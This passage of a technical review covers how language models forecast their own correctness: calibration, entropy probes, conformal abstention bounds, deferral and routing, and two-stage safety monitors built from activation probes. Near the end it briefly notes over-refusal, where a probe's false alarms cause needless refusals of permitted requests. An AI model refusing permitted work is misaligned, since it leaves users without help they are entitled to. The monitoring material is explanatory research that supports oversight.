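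Researchers check the result with a reliability diagram, sorting the forecasts into bins and plotting each bin's average forecast against the share of answers that were right. Kalai and colleagues illustrate calibration with a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. Forecasts are calibrated where the points lie on the diagonal and overconfident where they fall below it. In the example, the seven scores above 0.5 average 0.79, but only 71% of those answers were right. The other three average 0.27, and 33% were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between forecast and accuracy, weighted by the number of questions in each bin, which here is 0.07.

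A forecast can be calibrated and still be useless for choosing which questions to answer. If the system gave every question a probability of 0.6, its calibration error would be zero, but the forecast would not separate the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalises both poor calibration and poor separation. It is 0.16 for the ten scores and 0.24 for the constant forecast.

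*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) used the Brier score to compare linear probes with the confidence that models state in words, testing three models on trivia and three on school maths. The probes did better in five of the six comparisons. On trivia they scored 0.10–0.12, against 0.12–0.27 for stated confidence. They also needed little labelling, since training on 10 sampled answers per question instead of 100 hardly changed the results and sometimes improved them.

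The probabilities a chat model assigns to its own answers may also need correction. Kalai and colleagues note that training after pretraining can undo a model's calibration. They reproduce OpenAI's diagrams for GPT-4, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

### Training on disagreement instead of errors

Correctness labels cost money and tie a probe to the questions someone has marked. An earlier line of work avoided them by using disagreement among a model's own answers. Semantic entropy requires sampling several answers, usually ten, and grouping those with the same meaning. If a share $q_k$ of the answers falls in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

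$$H = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

Three samples that all name Paris, in whatever wording, give 0. Naples, Rome and Berlin give $\log 3$, or about 1.10.

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, so Kossen, Han and colleagues (*Semantic Entropy Probes*, 2024) trained logistic regressions to predict from a single activation whether semantic entropy would be high or low. Their AUROC was 0.7 to 0.95 at the end of a short answer and only slightly lower at the last prompt position. When the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and the predicted chance of high entropy fell, although the probe had not been trained on prompts with passages.

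On familiar datasets, the entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness. On datasets left out of training, their AUROC was 2.2 to 10.5 points higher, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that correctness probes may learn which subjects a model is bad at, which does not carry over to other questions. The entropy probes can also use shortcuts. On one biomedical dataset, they probably benefited from recognising yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers.

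The entropy probes were still less accurate than the methods that draw ten samples. Later work suggests that this gap comes partly from the training target. In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025), each model answered a trivia question and then judged its answer, and a probe used the model's activations to predict whether the answer was correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.87–0.90 on four models, compared with 0.79–0.84 for semantic entropy. Also, an error that a model repeats in every sample produces no disagreement, so a probe trained to predict disagreement will tend to miss errors like the confident ones that Sadeghi and Becker found.

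### A bound on the error rate

Good calibration on past questions does not by itself guarantee anything about future ones. Conformal methods choose the threshold so that a counting argument bounds future errors, even if the scores are badly calibrated. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij et al., 2024) applied this approach to open-ended questions by checking whether sampled answers matched one another. The method kept the hallucination rate within the chosen bound on several datasets.

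One version, conformal risk control, works as follows. Take $n$ labelled questions, called the calibration set, and a permitted error rate $\alpha$. Lower the threshold as far as possible while

$$\text{wrong answers given} + 1 \;\le\; \alpha\,(n+1)$$

With 199 questions and $\alpha = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 10, so the threshold may let through up to nine wrong answers. The extra 1 counts the next question as a wrong answer, which is the worst case. By the counting argument that Xie and colleagues used for their stopping rule, the chance that the next question receives a wrong answer is at most 10/200, or 5%.

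The formula also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. Even with no wrong answers, $n$ must be at least $1/\alpha - 1$, which is 19 for a 5% bound. With fewer questions, the system abstains on everything. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) found that with about 20 labelled questions, the system could usually answer nearly as many questions as with 200. But for one combination of model and dataset, it abstained on everything at every calibration set size. The score there measured agreement among samples, and the model gave the same wrong answer in all its samples so often that no threshold could meet the target.

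The bound covers the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, so if the system answers only half of them, a 5% bound allows 10% of its answers to be wrong. The bound also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, as *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) notes. With 199 calibration questions and nine permitted errors, the true error rate usually falls between about 2.5% and 8.5%, and it exceeds 5% for nearly half of all calibration sets. Finally, the bound applies to answers marked wrong, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that exact matching can mark a valid answer wrong when the reference list omits it. This would make the system abstain more than it needs to.

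A target for the error rate among answered questions has a minimum price. If the model would get a share $\mu$ of all questions wrong, and at most a share $\alpha$ of the answers given may be wrong, the system must abstain on at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of the questions. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives a general form of this limit. For the ten questions, with $\mu = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, it is one third. Reaching it would require every abstention to fall on a wrong answer. The scores in the table need 70% abstention to meet the same target, and most of that difference is the cost of imperfect ranking.

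### When the questions change

The counting argument assumes that the next question could just as well have been one of the calibration questions, which statisticians call exchangeability. This assumption fails if users start asking harder questions, or if the calibration questions came from a public benchmark rather than from users.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* shows how the guarantee weakens when the mix of questions changes. If, at every threshold, the share of questions that the system would answer wrongly is at most $d$ higher in the new mix than in the old one, the expected error rate is at most $\alpha + d$. Finding $d$ requires labels from the new mix.

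In practice $d$ can be large. *Pause and Reflect* set thresholds on an easier dataset and tested them on a harder one, and for two models the error rate reached several times the target. When the thresholds were set on the harder dataset and tested on the easier one, the system abstained too often. A third model, which was about equally accurate on both datasets, stayed close to the target in both directions. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, the error rate exceeded its target in 14 of 16 transfers between datasets, and a variant that adjusts as it goes did no better.

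The order of the questions can also matter. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) rearranged test questions into unfavourable sequences, such as easy ones before hard ones. On two sequences of school maths problems with a 5% target, standard conformal risk control failed in all ten runs, with an error rate of 5.4% on one sequence and 14.6% on the other. The paper's own method, which aims to keep the error rate within the target at every point in a sequence, did not fail in any run of the 16 settings tested.

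The probes' own calibration can fail just as badly. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) trained a probe to judge when a video model had seen enough of a clip to answer a question. The probe's expected calibration error was 0.10–0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. It classified 13.8% of the outside cases correctly with the old threshold and 86.8% with a threshold chosen on the new data. These two figures add up to almost 100%, which would happen if the old threshold put nearly every case in the rarer class. In that case, the new threshold would do little better than always choosing the more common class.

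Other results are more encouraging. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trained probes on models that grade other models' answers and reports good calibration on new kinds of data. *Knowing When to Quit* moved an abstention probe between school maths and olympiad problems without retraining, and the probe beat every baseline in both directions. But that test compared methods at the same abstention rate, so it shows that the probe's ranking carried over but not whether its probabilities did. Both datasets also contain only maths problems. Similarly, Tsatsos found that rankings of harmful prompts carried over to a new dataset better than thresholds did.

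A modest number of new labels can correct a threshold. In *Pause and Reflect*, 25 labelled questions from the new dataset restored control of the error rate in every case, though the system then answered fewer questions. Fewer fixes are available without labels. *Have I Seen Enough?* points out that temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number, cannot move any score across a probability of 0.5. It also found that relabelling can hurt slightly if the share of positive cases has not changed, and an operator may not know whether it has.

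### Blocking unanswerable database questions

Some systems need to decide whether to answer before the model writes anything, because its output is a program that will run. *LatentRefusal* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. If a user asks about a column that does not exist, the model may use a similar one, and the query will run and return a plausible but wrong number.

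The probe reads the activations of the whole prompt at one middle layer, before the model generates any SQL. Most of the prompt describes the database's tables, and the only sign that a question is unanswerable may be a single word that doesn't match anything in them. The probe is therefore a small four-layer transformer with 19 million parameters rather than a single direction. It outputs the probability that the question is answerable, and the system abstains if that probability is below a threshold. Such designs descend from the "reject option" in pattern recognition, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970.

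The table shows F1 for detecting unanswerable questions. All but the last row use Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Company data | AMBROSIA (ambiguous questions) | SQuAD 2.0 | TriageSQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 72.7 | 58.0 | 82.4 | 66.6 |
| SAPLMA, an earlier activation probe | 97.8 | 81.2 | 76.8 | 82.6 |
| LatentRefusal | 98.8 | 80.9 | 88.6 | 87.0 |
| Prompting DeepSeek to judge the question | 97.2 | 70.3 | 87.4 | 77.8 |

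Ren and colleagues report an average F1 of 88.5% on both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The decision takes about 54 milliseconds, including 2 for the probe, while drawing ten samples takes at least half a second. However, asking a larger model, which requires no training, came within about two points on the company data and SQuAD 2.0.

The F1 scores do not show how much coverage the system loses by blocking answerable questions. On TriageSQL, the probe caught 99.8% of the unanswerable questions, but its precision was 77.2% and its accuracy 85.0%. These figures imply that about half the questions were unanswerable and that the system blocked roughly 30% of the answerable ones. Blocking every question would therefore score an F1 of about 67, which is what semantic entropy achieved. Higher coverage would require a lower threshold, and Ren and colleagues do not report results across the full range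 of thresholds.

A linear probe scored only 70.4 on TriageSQL, but it apparently used activations averaged over the whole prompt. The table descriptions would have obscured the signal, so a linear probe at the last prompt position might do better. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes on the final token outperformed more complex ones at predicting whether answers would be correct.

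Like the Commit-Abstain policy of Nguyen and colleagues, LatentRefusal estimates answerability, so its output is not the $p$ in the threshold rule. The model can write a faulty query even for a question with a clear answer in the database, and the probe isn't trained to catch that. The probe also has trouble when a question asks for something close to what the database holds, such as "revenue" when it holds only gross profit. Ren and colleagues tuned the threshold on development data, without a conformal bound. The probe needs retraining for each new domain, which takes about 300 labelled questions and ten minutes on one graphics processor.

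### Deciding whether to release a reasoned answer

When a model reasons before answering, a system can wait until the reasoning is finished to decide whether to release the answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested this on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. For each question, the model must use given facts and rules to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

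Kirin trained a probe on the activations up to the line that announces the final answer and compared it with a classifier that used only surface features (the length of the text, the probabilities of its tokens and whether it hit the length limit). At 70% coverage, 92.6% of the accepted answers were right with the probe and 88.4% without it. On the 614 test answers, the probe reduced the errors among the 430 accepted answers from about 50 to 32. Averaged over all levels of coverage, it raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

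This probe was partly checking an answer that the model had already written. In an audit of 1,557 answers, 56% stated the correct conclusion in the reasoning before the final line. The result is still useful for deciding which answers to release, but it provides little evidence about forecasting.

To make a real forecast, Kirin trained another probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point. Its AUROC was 0.758, against 0.515 for token probabilities. Much of the difference reflected how hard the questions were. On 1,164 new questions, a baseline that also used the length of the required proof and other facts about the question scored 0.681, and the activations alone scored 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, a gain within the margin of error.

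The early probe added nothing measurable once the model had finished four answers to each question. Kirin compared it with a baseline that used the number of other answers that agreed, their length and token probabilities, and the features of the question. Adding the probe changed the area under the risk-coverage curve by 0.0004 or less on both logic and school maths. The probe carried some information that agreement did not, as it could still partly separate right from wrong among unanimous answers, with an AUROC of 0.69. But only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong, which left little room for improvement. The probe needs only 48 tokens rather than four complete answers, but a small language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens predicted correctness about as well.

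Agreement is also hard to beat when the system chooses among several answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used a well-calibrated probe to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each question, and this did about as well as a majority vote. The probe's overall AUROC came mostly from separating questions the model could answer correctly from those it couldn't. Among answers to the same question, its AUROC was only about 0.65 for the two models tested, no better than counting how often each answer appeared.

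## Passing the question to another model, a search or a person

A system that abstains on a question it may get wrong leaves the user without an answer. It could instead defer by passing the question to a larger model or a person, or by searching for information before answering. A forecast that the first model will probably get the question wrong is not enough reason to defer, because the larger model or person may be just as likely to get it wrong.

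### When deferral pays

Let $p_s$ be the probability that the small model answers correctly, $p_r$ the probability that the recipient does, and $c$ the extra cost of using the recipient, divided by the value of a right answer. If a wrong answer is merely worthless, deferral pays when

$$p_r - p_s > c$$

If a wrong answer also does damage worth $k$ right answers, the gain on the left grows by a factor of $1+k$.

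Suppose a right answer is worth 10 cents and a call to a large model costs 2 cents more than using the small one, so $c = 0.2$. A hundred questions fall into three groups:

| Group | Small model right | Large model right | Net gain per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy questions | 95% | 97% | −1.8 cents |
| 30 harder questions | 40% | 90% | +3.0 cents |
| 20 very hard questions | 5% | 10% | −1.5 cents |

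Even with perfect forecasts for the small model, the result depends on which questions the system passes on:

| Policy | Calls to large model | Right answers (expected) | Value minus extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model answers everything | 0 | 60.5 | $6.05 |
| Defer the 20 least confident | 20 | 61.5 | $5.75 |
| Defer everything below 50% | 50 | 76.5 | $6.65 |
| Defer only where the gain exceeds 0.2 | 30 | 75.5 | $6.95 |
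| Large model answers everything | 100 | 77.5 | $5.75 |

Deferring the 20 least confident questions loses money because both models get nearly all of them wrong. If wrong answers cost even a cent each, the system should abstain on those questions. A confidence threshold alone would be enough only if the recipient's advantage grew steadily as the small model's confidence fell.

The model that receives a question can be worse at answering it than the model that passed it on. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested deferral to Gemma 4 31B based on output probabilities rather than activations. When one small model passed on the tenth of questions it was least confident about, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 92.9%, which means the larger model was right 11 or 12 percentage points less often on those questions. For another small model, accuracy rose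 from 79.6% to 80.0%. *ReLope* (2026), which uses hidden states to decide when to pass questions about images to GPT-4.1, also warns that the large model can replace a right answer with a wrong one. The router with the highest AUROC therefore doesn't always give the most accurate system.

### Internal Confidence

Chen and Varoquaux (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, propose a forecast called Internal Confidence that requires no trained probe. They ask the model whether it can answer the question accurately, allowing only "Yes" or "No", but they don't let it write a reply. Instead, they take the scores $z$ that the output matrix gives those two words at the last prompt position:

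$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{No}}}}$$

They repeat this calculation at every layer and for each token after the question, which gives a grid of probabilities. Internal Confidence is a weighted average of this grid, which makes it a smoothed version of the model's own yes-or-no forecast. The weights are proportional to $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from the last layer or the last token, so the last layer gets about 72% of the weight and the layer before it about 27%.

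Smoothing raised the AUROC for predicting a correct answer, averaged over trivia, science questions and school maths, from 0.555 to 0.642 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.609 to 0.671 for Qwen2.5-14B. On trivia alone, the AUROC was 0.687 for Llama and 0.719 for Qwen. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trained directions scored 0.73–0.83 on trivia with other models and prompts, so doing without labels probably reduces accuracy somewhat.

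The main advantage of Internal Confidence is speed. On school maths, it took 0.3 seconds per question with Qwen, while methods that examine written answers took 10 to 181 seconds and had slightly lower AUROCs. On trivia, it took 0.2 seconds, but the best answer-based method reached an AUROC of 0.781 in about 12 seconds.

The default settings fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The unsmoothed P(Yes) had an AUROC of 0.396 for Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, and 0.433 for Llama, so both models tended to give "Yes" a higher probability on questions they got wrong. Chen and Varoquaux raised the AUROCs to 0.564 and 0.632 by using 100 labelled questions to find a better layer, but the method was then no longer label-free.

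Chen and Varoquaux also tested deferral on TriviaQA, with Phi-3 as the small model. When Phi-3's Internal Confidence fell below a threshold, the system either gave it web search results or passed the question to Llama 3.1 8B. In both tests, some threshold reduced the number of searches or calls without lowering accuracy. They show this reduction only as curves and don't state its size. It is unlikely to be large, since an early version of the paper reports an AUROC of only 0.562 for Phi-3 on these questions.

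### Deciding whether to search

For a search, $p_r$ is the same model's chance of answering correctly once it has the results, which can be far higher than $p_s$. In Kossen and colleagues' experiment, giving Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer tripled its accuracy on trivia questions. But a real search may return a passage without the answer, and some questions have no answer to find.

If a system ran a search whenever it predicted that Qwen3-1.7B would abstain, it would search only for questions about recent events. To also search for the obscure older questions that the model gets wrong, it would have to predict whether the model's answer will be correct.

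*Retrieval as Generation* (2026) describes a model that starts its output with a special token for either searching or answering. Its activations at the last prompt position form separate clusters for the two choices. Some separation is unavoidable because the final activation determines the scores for those tokens, so the clusters are weak evidence of a useful forecast. They also don't show that the model searches when a search would help.

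For systems that answer from retrieved text, *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) compared classifiers trained on different internal signals. Hidden states worked best in almost all the models, ahead of feed-forward outputs and attention weights, and the best layers were usually in the middle.

### Choosing among several models

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained a separate linear probe for each of five options: two 7-billion-parameter models, and gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Each probe reads activations near the end of the prompt and estimates the probability $\hat p_i$ that option $i$ will answer correctly. The router picks the option with the largest value of

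$$\hat p_i - \lambda \hat c_i$$

where $\hat c_i$ is the option's average cost, scaled to between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. This is the deferral rule extended to several recipients. Each option answered by majority vote over five samples. The results on 5,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, were:

| System | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone | 82.7% | $3.28 |
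| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Probe router, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Probe router, $\lambda = 0$ | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Router using text embeddings | 92.0% | $38.60 |
| Perfect choice for each problem | 95.7% | $6.44 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the router matches the most accurate single option at about 70% lower cost. But using medium effort for every problem saves just as much and loses only 0.6 points, so the router's own contribution is much smaller. It gains 0.7 points over medium effort for 7% more money. The bottom row shows that better forecasts could save much more, and that every option failed on 4.3% of the problems, where paying for a stronger one is a waste.

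The gains were also uncertain on the other two test sets. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone was right 94.5% of the time for $0.43, and matching that accuracy with the router cost $0.47. On the 2025 AIME, a harder competition, the router matched the 93.3% accuracy of high effort and cost about a third less. But that test has only 30 problems, and the match comes from one of many values of $\lambda$ tried on those same problems.

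The router that uses text embeddings sent 94% of the MATH problems to high effort, which explains why it saved so little. The results include only one setting of this router, so a better-tuned version might do better. Comparing the forecasts directly is more informative. On MATH, probes on gpt-oss-20b and the two Qwen maths models reached an AUROC of 0.84–0.86, compared with 0.76–0.78 for classifiers that used the problem's words.

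More reasoning seemed to make success harder to forecast. As gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort rose from low to high, the probe's average AUROC on maths fell from 0.78 to 0.64. About four fifths of that fall came from 30 AIME problems, while the AUROC on MATH stayed near 0.85. On nearly 3,000 problems from another competition, the AMC, the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69, so there is probably some real loss on problems of that kind.

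Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *IntroLM*, made the forecast part of the small model. They add a special token after the prompt and train a few extra weights that affect only that token, so the model's replies don't change. If the forecast is good, the model starts writing straight away from the activations it has already computed. If not, the large model has to read the prompt again. The table shows AUROCs for predicting whether Qwen3-8B will succeed:

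| Method | General questions and maths | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (DeBERTa-v3-large) | 0.758 | 0.718 |
| Classifier on the last prompt token | 0.871 | 0.810 |
| IntroLM | 0.891 | 0.863 |

Most of the improvement over the text classifier comes from the ordinary activations, and the special token adds less. The HotpotQA comparison may be unfair to the text classifier because the prompts average about 1,500 tokens, and Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues describe such classifiers as limited to 512.

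In a system that passes questions to Qwen3-32B, IntroLM reduced calls to the large model by an average of 30% on general questions and 41% on HotpotQA, compared with the text classifier at the same "reliability". Average delays fell by 15% and 18%. However, this reliability measure counts every question passed to the large model as correctly answered, even if both models get it wrong. In the worked example, passing on the 20 very hard questions would count as a gain of 19 right answers, when the expected gain is one.

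### Routing with another model's activations

A router doesn't need activations from every model it might choose. *LLM Router* (2026) uses one open model's activations to predict whether other models will answer correctly, including commercial models whose activations are unavailable.

Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, tested how well this works on unfamiliar tasks. They took the activation at the last prompt position from layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B and compared it with an embedding from a model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Their two benchmarks record how 11 and 13 models did on tens of thousands of prompts. Each prompt comes from one of several datasets, and the researchers left out one dataset at a time for testing. They scored a router by the average reward for its chosen models' answers minus $\lambda$ times their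 cost, averaged over 13 values of $\lambda$:

| Router | RouterBench, text → activations | SPROUT, text → activations |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best single model | 0.662 | 0.758 |
| 100 nearest neighbours | 0.662 → 0.701 | 0.753 → 0.773 |
| Linear (ridge) regression | 0.680 → 0.690 | 0.767 → 0.771 |
| Weighted average over datasets | 0.701 → 0.716 | 0.760 → 0.777 |

Activations improved every routing method on both benchmarks, with one exception on RouterBench. The gain depends heavily on the method, and is under half a point for regression on SPROUT.

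Text embeddings did badly here because they mostly capture which dataset a question comes from. When a question's own dataset was in the training data, more than 95% of its 100 nearest neighbours came from that dataset, so even a simple lookup worked well. When that dataset was left out, about four fifths of the neighbours came from a single other dataset, which was rarely the most useful one for choosing a model. A text router that performs well on questions from familiar datasets may be no better than always choosing the same model on questions from new ones.

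Qwen's activations can't reveal what is unique to another model, so most of this gain must come from a better description of the question. Ashuach and colleagues also found that a model's own activations predicted correctness little better than another model's did. One open model that reads every prompt may therefore be enough for routing.

### Passing a question to a person

People also make mistakes, and they may do worse than usual on the questions a model passes to them, because those tend to be hard. In an approach called learning to defer, the decision to hand over a question depends on the person's likely errors as well as the model's. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces this research to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020.

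Many systems still use only the model's confidence to decide when to defer. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a policy in which the model answers when its calibrated stated confidence is above a threshold and a person answers otherwise. The policy's risk measure counts only errors on questions the model answers, so the policy can meet its target even if the person does no better on the rest. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies experts with limited time. The system has to learn how accurate they are from feedback that arrives late and covers only some of the questions. A queue also makes deferral slower, so some questions may not be worth passing on when the experts are busy.

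Telling the person only that the model abstained can be harmful. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who were told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. It also cites work in which passing medical questions between models based on a confidence signal did not improve cost-efficiency.

An invented example shows how this could reverse the benefit. Suppose a clinician working alone is right on 850 of 1,000 cases. A model answers 700 of those cases, gets 665 right, and passes the other 300 to the clinician. If the clinician is right on 70% of those 300, the two together get 875 right. If the message about abstention lowers that rate to 60%, they get 845 right, five fewer than the clinician alone.

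A calibrated probability would tell the person more than a message that the model abstained. For example, if the model's answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" and has a 30% chance of being right, then "no" has a 70% chance of being right. The person also needs to know how often the model is right on similar cases, and whether the model lacks knowledge or the request lacks information. More information may not help, because *OmniMed-Jev* also cites evidence that clinicians rely too much on wrong advice. A trial of a probe's forecasts would have to measure the accuracy of the person and the model together, with and without the forecast.

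### A second check for risky requests

If a system predicts that a model will refuse a request because the request may be harmful, it should send the request to a checker, which decides whether any model should answer. A system that treats every predicted refusal as a lack of ability may pass a dangerous request to a more capable model that fulfils it.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes such an arrangement at Google. An activation probe that uses little compute scores every request, and two thresholds divide the scores into three bands. The probe classifies the clear cases at either end, and a language model that uses more compute classifies those in between. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more requests to the language model and increases the compute used.

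A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the probe in the earlier example of 10,000 prompts looks for harmful requests, and only 180 of its 1,160 alarms are right. A slower checker with 95% sensitivity and specificity then reviews only those 1,160 requests. If its errors are unrelated to the probe's, it flags 171 harmful requests and 49 harmless ones, which raises precision from about 15% to 78%. But the 20 harmful requests that the probe missed never reach the checker.

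By the account in *Exstill* (2026), several large developers use two-stage checks:

- At Anthropic, a linear probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic. Flagged exchanges go to a combination of a probe and a classifier that judges the reply together with its prompt.
- Google's probe passes about 8% of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pair is more accurate than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.
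- OpenAI's check for biological misuse starts with a fast topic classifier instead of an activation probe. A reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the response.

Google's two figures are not quite consistent. If every request cost the same to check, sending 8% to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them. The figures may describe different settings, or the requests passed on may be cheaper than average to check. Google found it hardest to keep the probe accurate when moving from short inputs to long ones.

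These systems look for misuse and don't predict whether the model will refuse, but the same arrangement could use a refusal forecast to reduce over-refusal. When a probe predicts a refusal but a harmfulness probe gives the request a low score, the system could send the request to a slower checker before declining. SafeSwitch acts on its probes' forecast immediately, so its false alarms lead to needless refusals. A slower check of requests with borderline scores might prevent many of these, though those users would wait longer for a response.
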